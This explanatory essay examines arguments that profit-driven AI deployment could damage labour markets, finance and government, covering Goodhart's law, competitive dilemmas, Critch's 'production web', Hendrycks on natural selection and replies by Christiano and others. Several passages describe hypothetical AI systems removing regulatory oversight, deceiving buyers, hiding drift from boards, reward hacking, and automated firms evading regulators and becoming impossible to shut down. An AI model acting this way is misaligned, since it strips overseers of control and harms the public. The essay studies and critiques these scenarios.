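# How profit-driven deployment of advanced AI could harm social systems

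## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Economic optimisation means choosing actions to raise a measurable economic quantity, such as profit, revenue, output or the time people spend on a product. Businesses did this long before computers, with accountants, sales targets and bonus schemes. Artificial intelligence (AI) can make them better at it, because an AI system can try far more options than a manager can, act on the results within seconds and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some economists, computer scientists and AI safety researchers argue that advanced AI used only in this way could damage social systems people depend on, including labour markets, the financial system and democratic government. They argue that most people could end up worse off even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

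The argument comes in several versions. Most of them need five premises:

1. Companies deploy AI to raise a measurable economic quantity.
2. That quantity leaves out part of what people value.
3. The harder a system optimises the quantity, the wider the gap between the quantity and what people value.
4. A firm that holds back while its rivals do not loses customers, investment or position.
5. The institutions that should correct the harm, such as courts, regulators and legislatures, act too late, or the same process weakens them.

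Harm might arise because the measured quantity differs from what people value. A firm that notices the harm might carry on because of competition, and nobody else stops it because institutions are slow. Critics can therefore dispute different parts of the argument. Some may accept the points about measurement and competition but expect regulators to catch up. Others may have no faith in regulators but think customers reward a careful firm.

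*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that if an economy is out of line with human wellbeing, the AI systems people build inside it probably will be too. O'Reilly's *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* argues more narrowly that, although experts usually mispredict technology, one class of risk is generally knowable in advance, the class that comes from a gap between how a company profits from its AI model and what is good for society.

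### Harm from systems that obey

Profit-driven deployment of advanced AI could harm social systems even if nobody intends harm and the AI is intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its operator wants. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary named after the film computer that kills its crew while following its mission, concludes that the most dangerous AI is "the one that obeys too well". Much other writing on AI risk concerns either misuse, where a person sets out to do harm with an AI system, or disobedience, where a system pursues aims that its operator does not want.

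That commentary treats two problems as one, though they need different remedies. In the first, the system acts like a genie that grants the words of a wish but misses its meaning. The owner is unhappy with the result and so has good reason to fix it. In the second, the owner gets exactly what they wanted and other people are harmed. Brookings imagines a company telling an AI system to maximise profits, and the system then working to remove regulatory oversight. Some owners would be appalled by this and others would be pleased. Better intent alignment would help the appalled owners but wouldn't protect the public from the pleased ones. It could even make matters worse, because a system that follows its owner's intent more closely serves a narrow aim more effectively.

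Systemic harm is damage to a shared system, such as a labour market or a democratic government, so it extends beyond the users of an AI system. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes it as emerging gradually as many AI systems affect markets, institutions and social structures, even when no single AI system misbehaves. One of its examples is trading systems that move prices faster than people can respond.

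### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what people value, and that only partly tracks it. Suppose a video service must choose which of two videos to show next. One would hold a viewer for 10 minutes that the viewer values afterwards, and the other would hold the same viewer for 14 minutes that the viewer regrets. If the company scores its system on minutes watched, the system picks the 14-minute video because it scores higher.

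Minutes watched is a reasonable measure of viewer satisfaction up to a point. People abandon most bad videos quickly, so a service that drops the videos nobody finishes will both raise its score and please its viewers. Near the top of the ranking, however, the remaining differences in minutes may have little to do with satisfaction. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone tries to use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

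*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and the video service could suffer from all of them. In the regressional case, minutes and satisfaction correlate imperfectly, so the top-scoring video owes part of its score to other things that keep people watching. In the extremal case, the relation between minutes and satisfaction holds for ordinary videos but fails for unusual ones. In the causal case, the company raises minutes in a way that doesn't affect satisfaction, such as starting the next video automatically. In the adversarial case, video makers learn how videos are scored and pad theirs.

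El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out when further optimisation is merely useless and when it does harm. They wrote the measure M as the true goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

They then found that the relationship between M and G among the options with the highest M depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between M and G fades among these options, but extremely slowly. If very large errors are common enough (the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal), the correlation turns negative, and pushing M further lowers G. They use "weak Goodhart" for the case where pushing M further is useless and "strong Goodhart" for the case where it is harmful.

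How selective a company can safely be depends heavily on how the errors in its measure are distributed. Suppose a measure correlates with the goal at 0.99, which is better than most companies achieve. If the errors are thick-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise against selecting more narrowly than the top 14 per cent of options, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors follow a bell curve, their approximate formula puts the limit for the same 0.99 measure at about one option in 50 billion. A recommendation system that picks ten videos out of millions is therefore safe if the errors follow a bell curve but well past the limit if they are thick-tailed, and its owner will seldom know in advance which is the case.

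The premise that stronger optimisation widens the gap holds only under certain conditions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, but still includes a category of cases where the measure stays informative under optimisation and the goal reaches its maximum. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is about the worst outcomes, also cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the real target.

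### Why the neglected things get worse

Pursuing a measure damages what it omits when both draw on the same limited resource. Otherwise, the omitted thing might be unaffected. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a content feed whose designer cares about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. The feed's value is the sum of its scores on all four. Because attention and screen space are finite, the squares of those scores cannot add up to more than 100.

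An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the designer can measure only ad revenue and engagement quality, and tells the system to maximise those, each rises to about 7.1 while diversity and wellbeing fall to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the measured score rises from 10 to about 14 while the total falls from 20 to about 14. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's run, which begins with a diverse feed and a healthy community, total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly, so a company that judged the system on its early months would have been pleased. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided that the neglected attributes can fall far enough and that gains elsewhere cannot make up for an unlimited fall in any of them.

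In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that people with several tasks shift effort away from the ones that are hard to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI. In its model, a system puts less effort than its designer would want into qualities that the evaluation leaves out. Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI agents gain tools, because tools interact in pairs, and 10 tools make 45 pairs while 100 make 4,950. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of behaviour that is checked shrinks towards zero. The result assumes that the evaluation score at least partly drives the system's behaviour. A system that had fully adopted its designer's aims would not neglect the unmeasured qualities.

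Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the danger comes from an AI's competence. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it acts at random, it will probably do no serious harm, because even getting a change accepted takes real skill. But under their conditions, a very capable agent that pursues a fixed and slightly wrong objective produces catastrophe. They also prove that an agent of suitably limited capability produces good results with the same objective. They acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been benign, and that developers could typically fix the objective.

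Profit is also an odd proxy because it is a means to other things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case where an agent earns a large reward for reaching a final goal, but must then wait a very long time before it can try again. If the scoring also grants one twentieth of that reward for standing at an intermediate point, the best policy is to stay there forever. The numbers favour this result, and real businesses do have to deliver something, but the example shows that a small error in scoring can be enough to keep an agent from pursuing the final goal.

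### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The Policymaker's *The biggest risks of AI don’t come from it getting smarter* gives the example of connected AI systems that ensure the delivery of one firm's inventory but might block other deliveries, including emergency services. If blocking them earns the firm $100 and costs everyone else $500, the firm's accounts show only the $100 gain.

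A firm whose proxy disappoints its customers will lose some of them, so it has a reason to choose a better proxy. The viewer who regrets 14 minutes, for example, may cancel a subscription. The firm gets no such signal when the harm falls on people who aren't its customers, as may happen when it replaces staff with AI and other firms lose those workers' business. Better measurement inside the firm will not change that. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) therefore argues that aligning individual AI agents is not enough, and that the institutions that coordinate their use need alignment too. It points to existing activity that is detached from human wellbeing, such as zero-sum financial speculation, and to activity that works against it, such as addictive products.

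### The pressure not to hold back

A firm might see all this and want to be careful. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, explains why it might not be. Two firms each choose between a careful and a hasty release of an AI product. The numbers show what each firm gains.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
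| **Firm A is hasty** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by being hasty whether B is careful (4 against 3) or hasty (1 against 0). Haste is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. The same holds for B, so both end up with 1, though they could have had 3 each if both had been careful.

The conclusion depends on the numbers in the table. If accidents and lawsuits cut the reward for being the only hasty firm from 4 to 2, a firm does best to be careful when its rival is careful, and the firms need only enough trust in each other to both choose care. The table also leaves out effects on the public. Firms that undercut each other's prices face the same dilemma, and their customers benefit from it. Competitive pressure harms society when firms sacrifice something other people need, so the argument also requires the premises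 about proxies and externalities.

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Bloomberg count from late October 2026 of future spending by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle on data centres, leases, equipment and energy. Alphabet alone accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. Some leases run for 30 years. The total is approximate because the companies report differently and some of the money is for other things, but the spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) puts expected spending for 2026 at $745 billion.

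Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion for spending on AI over five years. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions. Mills infers that the developers must outpace their competitors to earn a profit on that investment. That is plausible, because a company must pay its leases whether or not it has a product to sell, and delay is expensive when it has committed that much money. The figures are not evidence of which precautions, if any, a company will skip. Mills also quotes people who expect developers to find safe ways to scale, and notes the argument that legal liability gives them reason to.

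### Whether correction comes in time

In these models, most of the harm occurs because nobody revises the objective. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the designer change the proxy at regular intervals, the system produced value for the designer again, at least in theory. In an economy, companies, regulators, courts and voters share the work of revising objectives. The premise that they act too late assumes that they revise objectives more slowly than the harm builds up.

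A Brookings commentary gives reasons to expect institutions to lag behind AI. Approval before sale, as for medicines, assumes that the product won't change afterwards, but some AI agents continue to adapt. Existing rules also assume that a human makes the critical decisions, and agents can act too fast for that. The commentary overstates its case when it calls oversight impossible, since it also recommends stress tests, incident reporting, liability rules and licences for high-risk models. It is harder to assess whether AI could weaken the institutions themselves. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying, and a government that came to rely on taxing their profits would have less reason to restrain them.

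## The view that profit-seeking itself makes advanced AI dangerous

Several authors trace these problems to the economy in which companies build and use AI. They expect careful managers and better engineering to help only to a limited extent, because the same economic pressures would still determine which companies grow and which AI systems they use. They disagree about which pressure causes the harm. Some blame the pursuit of growth, some private ownership, and others competition of any kind, including between governments.

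### An economy that pursues growth

The "economic alignment problem" is O'Neill and colleagues' name for the difficulty of building beneficial AI in an economy that does not serve human wellbeing. They write from the standpoint of post-growth economics, which rejects growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as a goal for wealthy countries. Its supporters argue that more economic activity nearly always uses more energy and materials, that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have enough, and that growth in wealthy countries has been slowing anyway.

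O'Neill and colleagues are especially concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. They think that developing AGI in an economy devoted to endless growth would amount to training it to pursue growth. Taken literally, this is doubtful, since developers train their models to predict text, follow instructions and complete tasks, not to raise GDP. An indirect route is more plausible. AI companies want more profit, more data and a larger share of the market, so they fund the systems they expect to provide these. Their customers then use the systems to increase sales and cut costs, so even an AI system with no aims of its own could do little except serve growth.

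The indirect route is enough to justify concern about systemic harm. It gives much less support to the same paper's further claim that a superintelligent AI might treat people as resources for its own expansion. That would require the AI itself to adopt growth as a final aim.

The diagnosis has five parts, beginning with the speed of progress. O'Neill and colleagues estimate from data up to 2025 that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it more than triples each year and grows more than a thousandfold in six years. People tend to expect steady change, so governments may react too late. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the trend might not hold for real-world tasks.

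Another concern is the lack of restraint on AI, which could spread to almost every industry, replace mental work, make decisions and eventually improve itself. Effective accelerationism, a movement popular in Silicon Valley, welcomes these changes and wants free markets to guide them. O'Neill and colleagues object to the movement's faith in markets even more than to its faith in technology. They compare relying on markets to managing a 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system.

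Their third concern is the environment. Over 80 per cent of the studies in a recent review portray AI's environmental effects as positive, but most of those studies examine particular uses of AI and leave out its effects on the whole economy. Suppose AI halves the energy a factory needs to make each item. If lower costs then lead the factory to make three times as many items, its energy use rises by half. Economists call this the rebound effect. Its size matters because if output rose by only half, the factory would use a quarter less energy than before.

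The fourth part concerns jobs and inequality. Many economists expect AI to create new jobs as it removes old ones, as earlier technologies did, while many AI researchers think AGI could replace workers too quickly for that. O'Neill and colleagues quote the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers, raising unemployment and profits. "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," Hinton says. They also point to inequality between countries, since the industry relies on insecure data work in poorer ones while a few companies in richer ones capture the value.

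Finally, people may lose a source of meaning. O'Neill and colleagues compared how satisfying and meaningful workers find 417 occupations with estimates of how easily machines could do them. In estimates from 2013, the most automatable jobs tended to be less satisfying. In estimates from 2023, which account for large language models, this relationship weakened or even reversed, and the exposed occupations included teachers, therapists and senior executives. Exposure means AI could do some of the tasks, so these figures do not show that employers will replace the workers.

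The pursuit of growth explains why a factory would turn an efficiency gain into more output, but it explains some of the other problems less well. A company in an economy with no growth target would still have reason to replace workers with cheaper AI, and people might struggle to find a purpose in any economy that no longer needed their work.

### The production web

O'Neill and colleagues worry about what an economy aims at. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which humanity dies out even though nobody aims at anything worse than running a productive company.

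The story begins with technology companies competing to sell "management assistants", software that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them and even settle conflicts. Firms in nearly every industry use it to replace managers, sometimes including the chief executive, and firms that don't use it start to fall behind.

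Highly automated firms can negotiate and close deals faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities join with robotic manufacturers to form a self-sufficient network, which Critch calls the production web. One of its members develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages. Banks with human managers are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail they would need to work out what the companies are doing.

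For a while people do well, because the companies sell them plenty of goods at very low prices. The low prices also make the companies hard to challenge in court, because competition law in the story relies on the consumer welfare standard, which judges companies largely by their effects on consumers. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time the public agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities, which are also too well defended for anyone to shut down. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and their production gradually uses up or destroys things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

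Critch then retells the story with different details and the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending will benefit society. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must then do the same or lose importance. A much faster version begins with automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency and, within 150 days, have deals with almost every major company.

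These versions illustrate what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is an example. If something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. If you wanted to keep one person away from the restaurant, you might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

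Competitive pressure keeps the production web going in a similar way. Any firm that keeps its human managers loses business to faster firms, so correcting or shutting down one company's AI does not stop the process. Critch still sees value in making each AI system safer, but argues that people also need to reduce the pressure to produce and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Some processes of this kind can do good. For example, Critch endorses a proposal for regulators to compete in finding solutions to AI risks.

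The least convincing part of the story is that the companies stop serving people, since their shareholders also need drinking water. A company that did exactly what its shareholders wanted could compete just as hard and then spend the proceeds on them. The story's ending requires boards to have given up control, which could happen in small steps. For example, a board might start by reviewing its automated chief executive's decisions every week. If rivals with fewer reviews act faster, the board might switch to monthly reviews and later to none. This is another prisoner's dilemma, because every board might have preferred that they all keep the weekly reviews. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, describe similar steps.

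Much therefore depends on how far keeping people in charge slows a firm's growth. Suppose two firms start at the same size. If the firm with human oversight grows by 4 per cent a year and the firm without it by 5 per cent, the second is about 1.6 times as large after 50 years, and both could survive. If the rates are 10 and 20 per cent, the second is more than 75 times as large, and the firm with oversight hardly matters. Critch's story assumes a large difference, but he does not estimate it.

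### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also expects competition to push people aside, but draws on evolutionary theory. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, and Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all of them:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another. Companies and armies will adapt AI agents to different jobs, with different goals and different limits on what they may do.
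- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. Companies copy or buy more of the agents that perform well.

This process does not require genes. Web browsers went through a similar one when users abandoned Internet Explorer. Microsoft then moved to a new browser built on the same technology as its rival, Google Chrome.

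Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. By this definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, adds that AI systems behave selfishly when they help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors, because doing so reduces human control.

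Hendrycks expects selfish systems to spread because they have more options. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it can also break it when doing so is profitable. Suppose that one agent in ten follows the looser rule, and that its higher profits lead companies to copy it 1.2 times as fast as the others at each update. Agents of this kind make up about half the total after 12 updates and about 90 per cent after 24. Companies can cause this shift without wanting their agents to break the law, simply by copying what earned the most.

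Hendrycks considers several reasons why AI systems might evolve to cooperate with people, as animals often do with one another, and finds them all unreliable. Animals return favours, but only while the other side has something to offer, and people might have little to offer a far more capable AI. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems would have much more in common with one another than with people. Groups of cooperators can beat groups of selfish individuals, but a group of AI systems might do better without slower human members. An AI might also reason its way to morality. That would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and the AI acts on them.

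The three conditions show that selection will happen, but not which traits will spread. Dog breeding meets all three and has produced many dogs that are gentle with people. With AI, the outcome depends largely on what buyers reward and what they can observe. If customers can tell that an agent is deceiving them, they have good reason to replace it. Hendrycks accepts that being useful helps an AI system spread, but points out that merely appearing useful does too. Volkswagen's cars, for example, had low emissions during tests but much higher emissions on the road. The argument is therefore strongest where buyers cannot check what an agent does, or where other people bear the harm. Hendrycks also acknowledges that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on.

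### The moral objection

O'Neill and colleagues, Critch, and Hendrycks all warn about consequences. Someone could also object to profit-seeking on moral grounds without predicting a disaster, because using people merely as a means to profit might be wrong even if everyone became richer.

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) brings AI into a long Catholic tradition of argument about work and profit. An encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching, and this one is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on capital and labour during the industrial revolution. Leo XIII condemned employers who treated workers as things to be used for gain. He also argued that a wage could be unjust even if the worker had agreed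 to it, because poverty leaves people little choice. Soon after his election in 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of *Rerum Novarum*, and that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

*Rerum Novarum* also defended private property and rejected socialism, so it objected to how owners treat people, not to ownership itself. The same reasoning would apply to the early years of the production web, when workers receive generous payments, goods are cheap and nobody has yet gone hungry. Someone who thinks that work has a dignity beyond its wage could object that people have already lost something important, even though an economist who looked only at incomes and prices might approve.

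### Growth, ownership or competition

The disagreement about causes is clearer when one suspected cause, competition, is absent. If a single private company supplied all the world's advanced AI, it would have no rivals and could keep people in charge and test its systems for as long as it liked. Hendrycks tells an optimistic story of this kind, which he considers highly improbable, in which one laboratory dominates the market and its trustworthy researchers make sure that its AI benefits everyone. Even if this happened, O'Neill and colleagues would have reason to worry unless the laboratory also stopped pursuing growth, since a monopoly can seek profit as eagerly as any other company.

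If worker cooperatives developed all AI and competed for customers, O'Neill and colleagues would expect better results. They cite research suggesting that democratic and not-for-profit businesses are more likely to meet real needs and respond to environmental problems. But Critch's process could continue, because a cooperative with slow human managers might still lose orders to one that had automated. The slower cooperative's members might accept lower incomes to keep their jobs and their say in decisions, but that would work only while the cooperative could cover its costs.

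Removing private profit might also leave the rivalry between states in place. Suppose that two hostile governments own all the AI developers in their countries. Hendrycks describes the driving force as competition, "be it economic or national", and gives the example of a war in which commanders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give them more autonomy, but are certain to lose the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. They may well take the risk. Critch imagines two countries that each promise total retaliation if their AI detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Involving people in the decision makes no difference in this story, because they have orders to act on the system's warnings.

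O'Neill and colleagues blame the "arms race" between technology companies as well as growth and profit, and they suggest either nationalising AI development or moving it to an international institution. National ownership could end the race between companies within a country, but state-owned companies would face much the same pressure as private ones if their governments were rivals. Of the two proposals, only an international institution would also address the race between states.

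## The views that better AI, institutions or growth can contain the harm

Many people accept that companies will use AI to pursue profit and that profit leaves out some of what people value, but they do not expect great damage. Some AI safety researchers think that most of the danger would disappear if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted. Some computer scientists and policy researchers expect AI's effects to arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Economists and technologists who favour growth think that holding AI back would do more harm than it prevented. A person can hold any one of these views and reject the others.

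### Intent alignment as the remedy

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, challenged the production web in the discussion of Critch's post. If each firm's AI really does try to benefit the firm's shareholders, the firm will still automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as cheaply as it can. Christiano asked where such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If drinking water were running out, he would expect the AI systems to work as hard to secure it as they had to build factories.

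Christiano also doubted that looking after people would put an owner at much of a disadvantage. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99 per cent of their income, while one owner reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. This estimate is, if anything, too pessimistic. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the owner's share falls by less than a third, and they end up nearly 7,000 times richer.

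Carl Shulman, another participant, thought governments would step in. In 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, so a handful of governments could force a slowdown if they agreed on one. He argued that honest AI advisers would give leaders a strong reason to agree by warning that they and everyone else were about to die. He compared this to avoiding nuclear war, where each leader's own life is at stake, and thought reasonably good intent alignment would remove most of the risk.

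Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. A system that makes the right decision 99.99 per cent of the time will make, on average, about 100 wrong decisions in a million. These errors matter if they build up, but much less if someone can find and correct them. Critch expected competition to make boards give up the chance to correct them, and doubted that the boards could agree to slow down.

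Christiano answered that an AI which keeps a board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment, so he and Critch disagreed partly about what the word means. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that people need to judge a system against intentions fixed in advance, because if they infer misalignment from a bad outcome, they can blame it for any failure after the fact. Großmann imagines an AI in 2000 that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its owners would probably have been delighted, and any harm transformers did decades later would not show that the AI had disobeyed them. By this standard, Critch's automated chief executive is misaligned if it hid the drift, but aligned if the board knew what it was giving up.

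They disagree more substantially about costs. Christiano thinks that firms can keep AI answerable to people at very little cost once the technical problem of alignment is solved. Critch thinks that even a small delay could matter, because the advantage of skipping it accumulates. Großmann doubts that anyone could certify in advance that a complex system will stay aligned in every situation it meets, and cites proofs that checking this is computationally hard or impossible in general. Those proofs concern the worst case, so they don't rule out systems that are reliable enough for most purposes.

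A better reply to Christiano is that a firm can harm people who are not its shareholders. For example, a plan might earn the shareholders $10 million and cost the residents of a nearby town $30 million. An honest and capable AI would report both figures to the shareholders and, if they approved the plan, carry it out. Christiano asked only how the firm would harm its own shareholders, so his question does not cover this case.

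One participant in the discussion pointed out that a firm can raise its share price while hurting even its own shareholders. It might pollute the place where they live, exploit them as customers who can't easily leave, or ruin another company they hold shares in. An AI that aimed to raise the share price would do all of this. Investors could in principle ask for something better, but Fox and Patel (2024) conclude in *Investor Preferences and Corporate Behavior* that even if a substantial portion of investors would rather give up some profit for another end, companies would probably not change greatly without fundamental reforms to how shareholders and managers govern them.

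Harm can also come from how obedient systems interact. Suppose ten funds own the same kind of bond, and each instructs an AI to sell if the price drops by 5 per cent. Each instruction is sensible for one fund, but once the price falls that far, all ten sell together and the price collapses. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues more generally that such interactions often have several stable outcomes, and that nothing guarantees that people who decide separately will reach a good one.

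Some of Critch's critics answered this too, arguing that if each owner had an aligned AI, the owners could ask their AIs to work out how to cooperate. That might well help the ten funds, since they all lose from a crash and each has an AI to negotiate for it. It would do less for the town, whose residents have no part in the negotiation unless a court, a regulator or a law gives them one.

Christiano never claimed that alignment would deal with every danger. In an interview with Filan (2021), he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. Of the other risks he described, the one that scared him most was that AI would change how people think about what they want. A society could then settle on values that its members would once have rejected, and be content with them. His objection is strong against the ending of Critch's story, in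 which the firms' own shareholders die of thirst, but weak against the claim that AI could harm people who own nothing and have no say.

### Institutions that set the pace

Protecting people outside the firm depends heavily on how quickly AI changes their lives and how quickly institutions respond. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of human and organisational change will limit the speed of AI's effects more than technical progress will. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They called AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, meaning that it could transform society without being a separate species with plans of its own.

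Kapoor and his colleagues sort opinions about AI by whether a person takes seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. They describe people who accept the power but ignore the obstacles as technological determinists. They place many chief executives of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slowing down AI's capabilities as the main way to keep people safe. People who see the obstacles but not the power tend to treat today's professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and his colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

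Kapoor and his colleagues use medicine as their main example. A determinist might expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic might reply that AI can speed up drug discovery but that clinical trials will still take years. They agree with the sceptic that trials are an obstacle, but ask how to make them faster, such as by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

Their view is compatible with rapid AI progress, which they expect to continue, and they expect very capable models to remain widely available. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Results like these can become outdated within months,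 so their view is better supported by the fact that hospitals, courts and schools need time to reorganise, however capable the models are.

They also accept much of the concern about institutions. They call existing institutions an important source of stability, but think these need "serious reforms" to keep serving their purpose, and that adapting to advanced AI will take dramatic institutional change. They regard alignment as one defence among several, and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. They founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to study how to build resilience. They think there is time to improve today's regulators.

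People may have less time to notice mistakes in some places than in others. A hospital might need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a company can change its pricing software or the tone of its chatbot for every customer in a day. Harm from a badly chosen proxy objective is therefore likely to appear first where institutions put up the fewest obstacles. Firms also have reason to remove obstacles that slow them down, as the banks do in one version of Critch's story. Kapoor and his colleagues object to some friction, such as resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They will need to distinguish obstacles that only delay benefits from those that give people time to notice a mistake.

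A more direct reply is that AI could weaken the institutions that are supposed to adapt to it. The legal paper *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) argues that when people hand over tasks that demand wisdom and skill to machines, institutions lose the expertise they have built up. A regulator might, for example, use AI to review safety reports and stop training junior staff to do it. The reviews might be faster and even better for several years. But when the companies it regulates learn how to get unsafe practices past the AI review, the regulator might have nobody left who could spot the problem. Hendrix summarises the argument in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, writing that this damage usually happens while AI is working exactly as intended.

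Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* adds that labour markets and public institutions were "already creaking before AI arrived". Governments had not obviously caught up by the autumn of 2026. In *AI*, a newsletter article that draws on a *New York Times* report, Michael Parekh (2026) describes their response so far as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". This does not prove that institutions will fail, since drafting and debate come before most good laws, and nobody has established here how much the loss of expertise weakens institutions. But if the effect is large, a slow arrival of AI would not help much, because institutions would be getting weaker during the extra time.

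### Growth as the main source of welfare

Advocates of growth object to looking for harms and slowing down to avoid them. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He concludes that only technology can sustain growth, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He blames excessive caution for holding back nuclear power and writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war.

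Slower growth does leave people worse off. If average income grows by 2 per cent a year instead of 3, it will be nearly 40 per cent lower after 50 years. People can also die because of delay. If a precaution delays by a year a treatment that would save 100,000 people a year, 100,000 people will die who could have been saved, without knowing that the precaution was the cause.

Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, and the rest goes to others, largely through lower prices. This beneficial externality implies that profit gives firms too little reason to develop new technology, so government restraints might make the shortfall worse. Defenders of competition add that it has historically increased consumption, because rivals find cheaper ways to make things, without using up everything people need.

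Profit may also be a better guide than it looks. In *Arguments Against My Previous Post*, the economist David Friedman points out that people's behaviour reveals the dollar value they place on things, but nobody can observe how much happiness they get. He argues that we know how to build institutions that maximise dollar value but not happiness, so dollar value may be the best target available. His argument concerns efficiency more than growth, but it seriously challenges anyone who complains that profit is only a proxy without offering a measure that works better.

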